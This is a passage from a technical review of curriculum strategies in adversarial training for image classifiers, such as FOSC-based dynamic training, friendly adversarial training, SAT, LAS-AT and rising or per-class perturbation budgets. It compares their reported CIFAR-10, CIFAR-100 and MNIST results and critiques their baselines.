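$c$ is how much more the loss could rise within the budget if the gradient stayed the same. Suppose an image has two pixel values, the budget is 8, and the gradient is $(3, -1)$. If the attack has raised the first value by 8 and left the second alone, then $c = 8 \times 4 - 8 \times 3 = 8$. Lowering the second value by 8 would add about 8 to the loss and, if the gradient stayed the same, reduce $c$ to zero.

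A value of zero means that no small change within the budget can raise the loss to first order. Either the gradient is zero, or the attack has pushed every pixel value with a nonzero gradient to the edge of the budget in the direction that raises the loss. A zero doesn't prove that the attack has found the worst image, because a much higher maximum may lie elsewhere in the budget, and the gradient can round to zero when the network is extremely confident.

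To test the measure, Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 and sorted attacked test images by their FOSC values. Groups with lower values had lower accuracy and higher loss. In another experiment, they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs. The resulting model was more robust than one trained on PGD throughout, and PGD found better-converged examples late in its training. They concluded that strong attacks are unnecessary early in training and may be harmful.

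Their *dynamic training* sets a threshold for FOSC that falls during training:

$$c_t = \max\left(c_{\max} - \frac{t\,c_{\max}}{T'},\; 0\right).$$

Here $t$ is the epoch. The CIFAR-10 experiments used $c_{\max} = 0.5$ and $T' = 100$, with 120 epochs in total. PGD takes up to ten steps on each image, but stops as soon as the image's FOSC value falls below the threshold. The threshold is 0.25 at epoch 50 and zero from epoch 100 onwards, when nearly every image gets all ten steps. The model therefore trains on loosely optimised examples early and well-optimised ones late, and the number of steps can differ between images in the same batch.

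Wang and colleagues argue that a step-count curriculum can't control difficulty this precisely, because PGD steps have a fixed size and extra steps may overshoot a nearby maximum. Their experiments show diminishing returns more clearly than overshooting. With a step size of $\varepsilon/6$, training with 10 to 40 steps produced models of very similar robustness. But FOSC fell consistently towards zero with each step on the 20 individual images they tracked.

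They also prove that training approaches a stationary point of the robust risk, up to an error proportional to the largest FOSC value allowed. The bound is lowest when the attack is accurate throughout training, so it doesn't explain why starting with weak attacks would help.

### Stopping near the decision boundary

*Friendly adversarial training* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020, *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*) needs no schedule. It runs PGD until the model misclassifies the image, then for $\tau$ more steps. If the model never misclassifies the image, the attack takes all its steps. Suppose each step moves a pixel value by 2/255 and the model first gets the image wrong after step 3. With $\tau = 0$, the attack stops there, having moved no pixel value by more than 6/255. With $\tau = 1$, it takes a fourth step and can use the whole budget of 8/255.

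The stopping rule approximates a different target from the usual highest loss. If the model can be fooled at all, friendly training looks for

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta, x', y) - \min_{y'} L(\theta, x', y') \ge \rho.$$

The attack should choose the image with the lowest loss among those for which the model ranks a wrong label above the correct one by a margin of at least $\rho$. The argument for this is that robust accuracy counts an image as wrong however far the attack goes past the decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues say that going far past it mixes altered images of one class with unaltered images of another, making the classes hard to separate. In a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, the internal representations of the classes overlapped heavily under full PGD, but not under PGD with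 $\tau = 0$.

Early in training the model is easy to fool, so most attacks stop after a few steps. As it becomes more robust, the attacks run longer. Zhang and colleagues saw the average number of steps rise during training, with small jumps whenever they cut the learning rate. The attack rule $A$ never changes in this method, so the attacks get stronger only because the weights change.

Sitawarin's method, SAT, adds a schedule to a similar stopping rule. Its general form is

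$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \psi(x+\delta) \le \lambda,$$

where $\psi$ measures how difficult the altered image is, and $\lambda$ rises during training. In the version called P-SAT, $\psi$ is the probability the model gives to the most likely wrong class minus the probability it gives to the correct class. This difference is $-1$ for a confidently correct answer, 0 at the decision boundary and 1 for a confidently wrong answer. PGD stops on an image once the difference exceeds $\lambda$.

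At $\lambda = 0$, P-SAT stops where friendly training with $\tau = 0$ does. At $\lambda = 1$, the constraint has no effect, and P-SAT is standard adversarial training. One schedule Sitawarin and colleagues used keeps $\lambda$ at 0 until epoch 30 of 100, then raises it steadily to 1 by epoch 70. Training therefore moves from barely misclassified images to confidently misclassified ones.

The purpose of SAT is to make the loss a smoother function of the weights. Sitawarin and colleagues start from a bound by Liu and colleagues on how much the gradient of the worst-case loss $R$ can differ between two sets of weights:

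$$\|\nabla R(\theta_1) - \nabla R(\theta_2)\|_2 \le a\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\|_2 + 2\varepsilon b.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ describe how quickly the gradient of the ordinary loss changes with the weights and with the image. The term $2\varepsilon b$ doesn't shrink as the two sets of weights get closer, because the attacks against them can still be at opposite ends of the budget. This happened in the two-feature example when $w_2$ changed sign. Smaller perturbations make such jumps smaller, so a curriculum that stops the attack early should smooth the loss.

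A second version, H-SAT, directly limits the curvature of the loss, measured by the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. Curvature is a poor measure of difficulty. In a two-class logistic model, it is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, and $p(1-p)$ is about 0.01 both when the model is 99% sure of the correct answer and when it is 99% sure of the wrong one. H-SAT takes about 50% more computation than standard adversarial training, while P-SAT takes slightly less.

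On CIFAR-10, both versions reached smoother parts of the loss than standard training did. It is less clear whether this is why they help. P-SAT had the smoothest loss, but its gap between training and test robust accuracy was 2.33 percentage points, almost the same as the 2.42 of standard training. H-SAT had the smallest gap, at 2.08.

### Learning the attack settings

*LAS-AT*, by Jia, Zhang and colleagues, replaces the hand-written rule with a second neural network. This strategy network takes an image and assigns a probability to each choice of budget, step size and number of steps. The training procedure samples one combination from these probabilities, runs PGD with it, and trains the classifier on the result.

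The strategy network learns from a score with three parts. Let $x_a$ be the altered image and $\hat\theta$ the classifier's weights after one trial update on $x_a$. Let $\hat{x}$ be the same image attacked against $\hat\theta$ with a standard ten-step PGD at 8/255. The score is

$$L(\theta, x_a, y) - 2\,L(\hat\theta, \hat{x}, y) - 4\,L(\hat\theta, x, y).$$

The first term favours attacks that do a lot of damage to the current classifier. The other two favour attacks that improve its robustness and its accuracy on unaltered images. Gradients can't pass through a choice such as the number of steps, so Jia and colleagues use REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning that makes high-scoring choices more likely. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the first term alone gave 49.06% accuracy under AutoAttack, and all three gave 49.89%.

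LAS-AT's strategy network can set the budget to any value from 3/255 to 15/255. It used the whole range at the start of training, but by the end it mostly used a few large values. Any benefit may therefore come as much from the changing budget as from the changing search. In one comparison, LAS-AT took 365 minutes to train, against 261 for standard adversarial training.

### Results under AutoAttack and with stronger baselines

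The early papers compared their curricula with the original CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. The results below are for WideResNets, the larger networks that most of this work uses. Wang and colleagues reported the first three rows, and Zhang and colleagues added the last two. C&W is PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss.

| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
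| Step-count curriculum | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Dynamic training | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |
| Friendly training, budget 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly training, budget 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |

With the usual training budget, friendly training improved clean accuracy by about two points but barely changed robust accuracy. Its larger gain came from doubling the training budget, not from changing how hard the attack searches. Dynamic training improved robust accuracy by 2.9 points against PGD but only 0.5 against C&W.

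The baseline in these comparisons was weak. Jia and colleagues report 55.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD for standard adversarial training with early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best epoch instead of the last one. That is higher than the accuracy of any curriculum in the table. Their network was slightly deeper and their training settings differed, so early stopping may not explain the whole difference. Still, gains of up to four points over the weak baseline are little evidence that a curriculum beats a well-trained model.

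Two later comparisons used AutoAttack and included early-stopped baselines. They also included TRADES, a variant that trains on unaltered images and penalises the model when the attack changes its output. These are their results for a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Reported by | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, early stopping | Sitawarin and colleagues | 86.18% | 49.72% |
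| TRADES | Sitawarin and colleagues | 88.08% | 45.83% |
| Dynamic training | Sitawarin and colleagues | 86.72% | 45.38% |
| H-SAT | Sitawarin and colleagues | 85.56% | 47.25% |
| P-SAT | Sitawarin and colleagues | 86.84% | 50.75% |
| Standard, early stopping | Jia and colleagues | 85.17% | 51.69% |
| TRADES | Jia and colleagues | 85.72% | 53.40% |
| Friendly training | Jia and colleagues | 87.97% | 47.48% |
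| LAS-AT | Jia and colleagues | 86.23% | 53.58% |
| LAS-AT with TRADES | Jia and colleagues | 85.24% | 54.15% |

Dynamic training lost its advantage and was 4.3 points less robust here than early-stopped standard training. It also did worse with a smaller network, and with both networks on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Friendly training did worse than this baseline too, but that comparison is less reliable. Its accuracies under 20-step PGD and C&W in Jia and colleagues' table are identical to those Zhang and colleagues reported for a slightly shallower network trained at 16/255, so the model may not have been trained under the same conditions as the others in the table.

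P-SAT led by one point with this network. With the smaller network, it gained 3.3 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and lost 0.65 points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the smaller network gained 6.1 points of clean accuracy and 1.0 point of robust accuracy, but the WideResNet gained only 0.02 points of robust accuracy. Training settings matter more than these differences. TRADES scored 45.83% in one comparison and 53.40% in the other, with the same architecture and the same test. P-SAT's 50.75% is below the standard baseline that Jia and colleagues trained.

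An improvement in clean accuracy isn't strong evidence for a curriculum either, because simpler methods can also gain clean accuracy by giving up robustness. With a low penalty, TRADES had 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% accuracy under 20-step PGD, according to figures that Zhang and colleagues quote. Friendly training at 8/255 was 0.7 points more accurate on clean images and 3 points less robust, although it used a slightly different network. Combining friendly training with a high-penalty TRADES raised clean accuracy from 84.92% to 86.60%, while accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 56.61% to 55.98%. Accuracy under PGD varied by about 0.2 points across repeated runs, so the loss of robustness was small but probably real.

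LAS-AT has the most consistent gains. Jia and colleagues added it to standard adversarial training, to TRADES and to adversarial weight perturbation, which also perturbs the weights during training to find flatter parts of the loss. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.75 to 3 points for all three methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. It also beat a random search over the same attack settings. Since the strategy network can choose budgets well above 8/255, these results don't show that changing the search alone would help.

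Weight averaging is a harder test, because it can add about a point of robust accuracy without any curriculum. Jia and colleagues compared their best method, LAS-AT with weight perturbation, with a much larger WideResNet-70-16 from Gowal and colleagues' study of weight averaging, network size and other training choices. That model's AutoAttack accuracy of 57.20% was the highest at the time among models trained without extra data. LAS-AT with weight perturbation reached 57.61%. The 0.4-point lead is too small to credit to the attack schedule, especially as the method also perturbed the weights.

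The benefit of a search curriculum is much clearer when standard adversarial training fails altogether. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Sitawarin and colleagues let the attack change each pixel by up to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.5 that would let an attacker turn every image the same grey. Standard training produced a network that gave the same output for every image, with 11.22% accuracy, and changing the optimiser, learning rate or random seed didn't fix it. TRADES kept its clean accuracy but had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 65.71% for dynamic training, 58.50% for P-SAT and 54.10% for H-SAT.

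On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, standard training with a budget of 16/255 reached only 49.10% clean accuracy and 28.00% under AutoAttack. H-SAT raised these to 69.10% and 35.45%. But a curriculum isn't always worthwhile at a large budget. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and 24/255, standard training still worked and had higher accuracy under AutoAttack than dynamic training, P-SAT or H-SAT.

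## Curricula that change the perturbation budget

With a fixed perturbation budget, a more thorough search finds images that are harder for the model. A larger budget allows larger changes to each image, which can turn a feature that used to help the model into one that causes wrong predictions. Curricula that change the budget therefore change which features are worth learning as well as how hard the examples are.

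### Which features survive a given budget

In the two-feature example, feature 1 is $1.0y$ and feature 2 is $0.2y$. If both weights are positive, an attack with budget $\varepsilon$ changes the features to $(1-\varepsilon)y$ and $(0.2-\varepsilon)y$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, feature 2 still predicts the label after the attack, so a robust model should use it. Above $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the attack flips the sign of feature 2, which then predicts the wrong label. The last column gives the smallest weights that bring the worst-case score to 1, or zero weights if that is impossible.

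| Budget | Features after the attack | Robust weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.0y,\ \phantom{-}0.2y$ | 0.96, 0.19 |
| 0.1 | $0.9y,\ \phantom{-}0.1y$ | 1.10, 0.12 |
| 0.2 | $0.8y,\ \phantom{-}0$ | 1.25, 0 |
| 0.5 | $0.5y,\ -0.3y$ | 2.00, 0 |
| 1.0 | $0,\ -0.8y$ | 0, 0 |

A rising budget can therefore teach the model a feature that it must later unlearn. Suppose the budget rises steadily from 0 to 0.5 over 500 steps, with the same starting weights and learning rate as in the earlier small-step example. The weight on feature 2 climbs to about 0.26 by the time the budget reaches 0.2, then falls to just under 0.05 by the end of the ramp. With a constant budget of 0.5, the weight reaches zero after about 35 steps.

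The leftover weight does little harm here because $w_1$ has grown enough to keep the worst-case loss close to zero. But a loss that low also has almost no gradient left to shrink the leftover weight. The harm might be greater in a deep network, since its later layers could come to depend on features learned early in training.

*Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a linear classifier with many features. The proof assumes normally distributed data, where strong features have average $\mu_1$ and weak ones have a smaller average $\mu_2$. If the training budget lies between $\mu_2$ and $\mu_1$, updates never lower the weights on strong features and never raise those on weak ones. A budget that starts at zero doesn't meet this condition until it passes $\mu_2$.

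### Fixed budgets and the true label

A model trained with small perturbations may have higher clean accuracy simply because it is less robust at the full budget. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) directly compares CIFAR-10 models trained at 8/255 and at 16/255 with four existing methods, testing them at both budgets. GAMA is a strong gradient attack. "Weight perturbation" means adversarial weight perturbation combined with TRADES.

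| Method | Training budget | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% | 15.77% |
| Standard | 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% | 26.73% |
| Friendly training | 8/255 | 84.36% | 48.14% | 15.18% |
| Friendly training | 16/255 | 75.27% | 47.34% | 22.93% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.42% | 19.27% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.12% | 10.10% |
| Weight perturbation | 8/255 | 80.47% | 49.87% | 19.66% |
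| Weight perturbation | 16/255 | 71.63% | 40.55% | 15.92% |

The objection is correct for standard adversarial training, where using the smaller budget raised clean accuracy by 16 points and lowered robust accuracy at 16/255 by 11 points. Friendly training shows the same tradeoff on a smaller scale. But with TRADES and weight perturbation, the larger budget made every result worse, including robustness at 16/255. No method became more robust at 8/255 by training at 16/255.

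Addepalli and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between an image's label and its appearance. At 8/255, people can hardly see the change to a CIFAR-10 image. At 16/255, an attack on a robust model can make a frog look partly like a deer, but the training label is still "frog". At 32/255, many altered images plainly look like another class. This is like an attack in the two-feature example that has begun to cancel feature 1.

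This also complicates testing, because a model that calls a deer-like image a deer may be right, but an ordinary robustness test counts it as wrong. At 16/255, Addepalli and colleagues therefore prefer attacks that use no gradients, such as Square Attack, because these fool the model without making the image resemble another class. Under Square Attack, standard training at 16/255 still beat training at 8/255, 32.25% to 26.47%.

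### Budgets that rise during training

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) studied why large budgets make training difficult in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*. They proved that, for a linear classifier, zero weights give the lowest worst-case loss once the budget is large enough, as in the last row of the two-feature table. A model with zero weights gives every input the same answer. Deep networks usually start with small weights, near this useless solution, and a large budget makes it harder for training to move them away from it. In the first 2,000 updates of their CIFAR-10 models, larger budgets came with smaller gradients, smaller weight changes and a slower fall in training error.

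In the two-feature example, each step adds $\eta(1-\varepsilon)$ to $w_1$ while the hinge loss is positive, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $w_1$ grows half as fast as on clean data.

Some networks never recover. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and attacks can't change the output of a unit that is zero for every image, so adversarial training favours such "dead" units. If a whole layer dies, no gradient passes through it, and the layers after it produce the same output for every image. Liu and colleagues found this mostly in narrow networks with large perturbation budgets.

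Late in training, larger budgets have the opposite effect and keep the gradients large, so the weights don't settle. Liu and colleagues attribute this to abrupt changes in the attack. To test this, they moved a network's weights a small distance in two opposite directions and compared the attacks on the two networks. The perturbations were very similar when the weights moved along a random direction, but much less alike when they moved along the direction in which the loss curves most. Drift therefore depends on the direction of a weight update as well as its size.

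Their remedy is to start with no attack and raise the budget, on either a linear or a cosine schedule:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}(d) = \varepsilon_{\max}\frac{d}{D}, \qquad \varepsilon_{\cos}(d) = \frac{\varepsilon_{\max}}{2}\left(1 - \cos\frac{\pi d}{D}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the epoch and $D$ is the length of the schedule. The budget stops rising when it reaches its target. On CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is 16/255 and the target is 8/255, so both schedules reach the target halfway through. A quarter of the way through, the linear schedule is at 4/255 and the cosine schedule is at 2.3/255.

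A periodic version restarts the budget and the learning rate twice during the 200 epochs, saves a model at the end of each of the three periods, and combines the three models' predictions. The table gives accuracy at a test budget of 8/255. The last column is the lowest accuracy among five attacks.

| Network | Training budget | Clean | 10-step PGD | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | Constant | 71.75% | 43.78% | 41.35% |
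| VGG | Cosine | 74.94% | 43.94% | 41.12% |
| VGG | Linear | 76.44% | 43.91% | 41.61% |
| ResNet-18 | Constant | 81.38% | 45.00% | 42.74% |
| ResNet-18 | Cosine | 81.57% | 46.05% | 43.84% |
| ResNet-18 | Linear | 81.45% | 46.54% | 44.31% |
| Three ResNet-18s | Constant | 79.00% | 51.02% | 49.02% |
| Three ResNet-18s | Cosine | 80.10% | 51.43% | 49.46% |
| Three ResNet-18s | Linear | 79.74% | 51.40% | 49.32% |

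These gains don't seem to come from trading robustness for clean accuracy. The linear schedule made VGG, an older type of image network, 4.7 points more accurate on clean images with about the same robustness, and it made the ResNet-18 1.6 points more robust with about the same clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that good solutions exist at the full budget, but training with a constant budget often fails to reach them.

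The single-model results use the weights from the last epoch. Robust overfitting often lowers robust accuracy by then, and a schedule that keeps the attack weak for half the run might simply delay the overfitting. Most of the periodic version's benefit comes from restarts and the three-model ensemble, which raised robust accuracy by 6.3 points with a constant budget. The schedules added less than half a point to that.

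The schedules had a clearer advantage on MNIST with a budget of 0.4. They worked over a wider range of learning rates than a constant budget did, and warming up the learning rate didn't give the same benefit. The cosine schedule raised accuracy from 98.44% to 98.92% on clean images and from 80.42% to 83.22% under Square Attack.

Addepalli and colleagues combine a rising budget with a remedy for the label conflict, in a method they call Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training. At epoch $t$ of $T$, the budget is

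$$\varepsilon_t = \max\left(\frac{\varepsilon_{\max}}{4},\; \varepsilon_{\max}\frac{t}{T}\right).$$

With $\varepsilon_{\max} = 16/255$, the budget stays at 4/255 for the first quarter of training and reaches 16/255 only in the last epoch. Until it passes 12/255, the method trains much like TRADES with weight perturbation. After that, it alternates between two kinds of step:

1. A gradient attack alters the image, possibly enough to make it look like another class. The model doesn't have to repeat its prediction for the clean image. Its target is $\alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha) f(x + \hat\delta)$, where $f$ gives the model's class probabilities, $\hat\delta$ is an attack at a budget of at least $\varepsilon_{\max}$, and $\alpha$ sets the mix.
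2. A second attack raises the loss while keeping the altered image similar to the original, according to a learned measure of how different two images look to people. On these images, the model's prediction should match the one for the clean image.

Addepalli and colleagues report better results than standard training, TRADES and weight perturbation at both 8/255 and 16/255. They answer the objection by arguing that a model should resist changes that people would ignore, but not changes that would lead people to relabel the image. But the method changes the training targets and the attack as well as the budget, so its success provides little evidence about the effect of the rising budget alone.

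### Starting with clean images

The simplest schedule has a single jump, from no attack to the full budget. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adversarial Evolution Training, which uses clean images for the first 20 of 100 epochs and images attacked at 8/255 for the other 80. On a ResNet-50, a clean epoch took 19 seconds and an adversarial one 124, so replacing 20 adversarial epochs with clean ones cut total training time by 17%.

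In three comparisons on CIFAR-10 at a test budget of 8/255, clean accuracy rose by 1.4 to 2.8 points, and AutoAttack accuracy changed by between −0.02 and +0.87 points. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 44.07% to 45.85%, and AutoAttack accuracy fell from 16.63% to 16.23%.

All the CIFAR-10 models in these comparisons were weak. The standard baseline had about 36% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Addepalli and colleagues measured 48.58% for the same method at the same budget. TRADES had 19.61%, compared with 49.42% in their measurements. A clean start might help less in a well-tuned training run.

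Wang and colleagues also varied the number of clean epochs out of 100:

| Clean epochs | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 67.50% | 68.41% | 68.41% | 68.14% | 67.14% | 64.02% | 62.10% |
| Robust accuracy | 40.13% | 40.42% | 40.17% | 40.13% | 39.11% | 36.80% | 35.06% |

Up to 30 clean epochs did not reduce robustness. Beyond that, clean and robust accuracy both fell, so a simple tradeoff between them doesn't explain the drop. After 60 clean epochs, only 40 remain for adversarial training and the learning rate has already fallen by about two thirds, so the model probably doesn't have enough time to adapt.

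After a shorter clean phase, robust accuracy rose sharply once adversarial training began, within about five epochs for convolutional networks and about ten for a vision transformer. Wang and colleagues attribute this to features already formed in clean training, which adversarial training can refine instead of learning from scratch. They also suggest that clean training reduces later shifts in how the attack distribution is represented in the network's internal features, but they didn't measure these shifts.

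The switch changes the images about as abruptly as a budget change can. In the two-feature example, this abruptness helps the model unlearn the second feature. Clean training gives weights of 0.95 and 0.27. After a jump to a budget of 0.5, the loss stays positive long enough to bring the second weight to zero, which takes about 90 steps. The slow ramp kept the loss close to zero and left some of that weight in place.

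### A budget for each example

Images near the boundary between two classes may need a smaller budget than others, because a small change can turn them into the other class. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance Adaptive Adversarial Training*, keep a separate budget $\varepsilon_i$ for each training image and update it with a step of size $\gamma$:

$$\varepsilon_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \varepsilon_i + \gamma & \text{if the model is still correct under an attack at } \varepsilon_i + \gamma, \\ \varepsilon_i & \text{if it is correct at } \varepsilon_i \text{ but not at } \varepsilon_i + \gamma, \\ \varepsilon_i - \gamma & \text{if it is wrong at } \varepsilon_i. \end{cases}$$

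Balaji and colleagues then average the new value with the old one so that the budget doesn't change abruptly between epochs. If the model withstands 5/255 on an image but not 6/255, the budget for that image settles near 5/255 until the model improves. They report higher clean accuracy and a small loss of robustness. They accept this trade-off because, they argue, a uniform budget forces bad decision boundaries around images that are close to another class.

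Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Customized Adversarial Training*, raise each image's perturbation budget a little at a time and undo the last increase if the attack succeeds. They also make the label less certain as the budget grows, so that the model doesn't have to be fully confident about a heavily altered image. They claim improvements in both clean and robust accuracy. Since the softer labels alone can affect both, these improvements don't show that individual budgets avoid the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

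Both methods train with the smallest perturbations on the images that are hardest for the model, but a standard test attacks every image with the same budget. An image whose budget settles at 3/255 does not train the model against perturbations between 3/255 and 8/255. A schedule that ends at the full budget eventually covers that range, but these methods may never do so.

### A budget for each class

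Zhang and colleagues' method, RobustLT, varies the budget by class for datasets with many images of some classes and few of others. They test it mainly on CIFAR10-LT, a reduced version of CIFAR-10. At an imbalance ratio of 50, CIFAR10-LT has 5,000 training images in the most common class and 100 in the rarest. Models trained on such data tend to favour the common classes.

RobustLT uses a stronger attack on rare classes, which pushes more of their images across the decision boundary. Training on these images with their correct labels then moves the boundary back towards the common classes.

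Zhang and colleagues calculate how much stronger the attack must be in a two-class linear model where class $+1$ is $K$ times as common as class $-1$. The best boundary treats the classes equally if the attacked images of both classes are equally dense there, after counting how common each class is. For normally distributed data, this gives

$$(A - \varepsilon_{+1})^2 - (A - \varepsilon_{-1})^2 = \frac{2\sigma^2 \log K}{\|w\|_1^2}.$$

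$A$ is the average strength of the features, weighted by the model's weights $w$, and $\sigma$ is the noise in each feature. Suppose $A = 1$, $\sigma/\|w\|_1 = 0.2$ and the common class has a budget of 0.3. The rare class then needs a budget of about 0.45 if $K = 10$, and about 0.58 if $K = 50$.

For real data with several classes, they use a simpler rule based on $\sqrt{\log K_y}$, where $K_y$ is the size of the largest class divided by the size of class $y$:

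$$\varepsilon_y = (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon + \alpha\,\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{\log K_y}}{\sum_{y'} P(y')\sqrt{\log K_{y'}}}.$$

$P(y')$ is the share of training images in class $y'$, and $\alpha$ controls how much the budgets differ. The average budget per training image is still $\varepsilon$. Zhang and colleagues say that the exact square-root formula depends on their simplified model, and that the main lesson is to give rarer classes larger budgets.

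The usual settings on CIFAR10-LT are $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255$. At an imbalance ratio of 50, the rule gives the most common class a budget of 5.6/255, the second most common 8.0/255 and the rarest 12.9/255. The average over the ten classes is about 10.3/255, and most classes train above the test budget of 8/255.

The second part of RobustLT raises all these budgets from zero over the first part of training:

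$$\varepsilon_y^{(t)} = \min\left(\frac{t-1}{\beta T},\, 1\right)\varepsilon_y.$$

With $\beta = 0.8$, the usual setting on CIFAR10-LT, the budgets reach their final values after 80% of training. The ramp is meant to steady the attack distribution while the weights are changing fastest. Smaller budgets limit how far the attack can drift, and the paper's bound on the final robust risk depends on this drift.

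Their evidence for this effect is visual. They plotted the model's outputs on attacked images every ten epochs and found more overlap between successive plots with the ramp than without it. Smaller perturbations should increase the overlap anyway, because they keep the images closer to the originals. The plots don't show that the steadier distribution caused the better results.

The next table compares base methods with and without RobustLT, using a WideResNet-28-10 and a 20-step PGD test at 8/255. "Balanced loss" is AT-BSL, a method that also adjusts the model's scores for class frequency. The last column covers the eight rarest classes.

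| Base method | Imbalance ratio | Clean | Robust | Robust, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 74.31% → 78.07% | 35.07% → 37.15% | 24.45% → 28.14% |
| Standard | 100 | 51.01% → 53.12% | 25.18% → 27.23% | 10.87% → 13.73% |
| Balanced loss | 10 | 83.47% → 83.63% | 46.42% → 48.86% | 39.86% → 44.43% |
| Balanced loss | 50 | 77.09% → 77.61% | 37.98% → 42.11% | 28.60% → 35.98% |
| Balanced loss | 100 | 75.08% → 73.54% | 34.94% → 39.25% | 26.39% → 32.28% |

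Under AutoAttack, all six base methods that Zhang and colleagues tried also became more robust at a ratio of 50, by 0.1 to 2.9 points. The improvement depends on the network as well. For the balanced loss at the same ratio, a ResNet-18 gained only 0.5 points under PGD, compared with 4.1 for the WideResNet.

Part of the gain comes from giving up accuracy on the two most common classes. Calculated from the averages over all classes and over the rare ones, their robust accuracy fell from 75.5% to 66.6% and their clean accuracy from 95.5% to 92.7% for the balanced loss at a ratio of 50. Some of this drop comes from the intended shift of the boundary towards these classes. The most common class also trains at a reduced budget, which may lower its robust accuracy when tested at the full budget.

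In their ablations, Zhang and colleagues varied $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately. A larger $\alpha$ raised robust accuracy up to a point and then lowered it. A longer ramp improved both clean and robust accuracy up to $\beta = 0.8$ in their main example, but ramps that were too long gave high clean accuracy and less robustness, as the objection predicts. Their answer is to combine class budgets with a ramp of the right length, which can raise both accuracies even where class budgets alone may not.

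Zhang and colleagues note that on balanced CIFAR-10, researchers usually limit such a ramp to 20% of training and see little effect. Their own ramps last for 80% or more of training on CIFAR10-LT, 60% on CIFAR100-LT, and between 20% and 80% on a long-tailed version of Tiny ImageNet. Wang and colleagues saw a similar difference when training starts with clean epochs. Ten to thirty clean epochs worked best on their balanced data, while an earlier study of long-tailed data found 40 best. They suggest that a model may need longer to learn basic features when some classes have few images.

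## Attacks from earlier weights: forgetting and reuse

Adversarial training uses each attack for a single weight update and then discards it. The finished model might therefore fail on attacks that it resisted earlier in training. Replacing the discarded attacks also takes most of the computation in adversarial training. Both problems depend on how quickly attacks go out of date as the weights change.

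### Testing a finished model on its old attacks

Wang and Ding compare adversarial training to continual learning, in which a model learns a series of tasks and often forgets the earlier ones. They treat each epoch's attack distribution as a new task, and note that the model can't go back to the old ones. In one example, they made an attacked image of a ship early in training and kept it fixed. The model classified it correctly during the first three fifths of training, and at one point gave "ship" a probability of 41.79%. In the last two fifths, it misclassified the image, and the probability fell to 7.15%.

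They measured how common this is in three steps:

1. Divide training into five equal stages.
2. In each stage, store the attacked images that the model classifies correctly at the time.
3. After training, test the final model on the stored images from each stage.

The model had classified every stored image correctly, so each set started at 100%. These are the final model's accuracies for $\ell_\infty$ attacks:

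| Dataset | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.36% | 91.43% | 89.21% | 90.65% | 90.21% | 89.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.74% | 87.87% | 88.33% | 89.25% | 89.35% | 86.51% |
| SVHN | 88.61% | 92.52% | 92.45% | 92.91% | 90.18% | 91.33% |
| TinyImageNet | 58.98% | 81.53% | 80.70% | 81.05% | 75.83% | 75.62% |

Wang and Ding conclude that forgetting occurs on all four datasets and may be a general property of adversarial training. They found similar averages when they limited the overall size of an attack's change (the $\ell_2$ norm) instead of the largest change to any pixel value.

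Accuracy on the stored images starts at 100%, so some fall is almost certain even if the model forgets nothing. Suppose a model always gets 44% of attacked images right, always gets 34% wrong, and gets each of the other 22% right half the time, at random. Its accuracy is 55% at every stage. But of every 55 images it gets right at one stage, it will get an average of only 49.5, or 90%, right at the end. This apparent loss comes entirely from storing images that the model got right by luck. To separate forgetting from luck, Wang and Ding would also need to count the images that the model first got wrong and later got right, but their table includes only the losses.

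The model's accuracy on attacks of different ages doesn't fit the forgetting explanation well either. If the model forgot old attacks, it should do best on the newest ones. On CIFAR-10, it did slightly worse on attacks from the last stage (90.21%) than on attacks from the second (91.43%). On TinyImageNet, its accuracy was more than five points lower on last-stage attacks than on second-stage ones. Counting the $\ell_2$ experiments, accuracy was highest on last-stage attacks in only three of eight cases.

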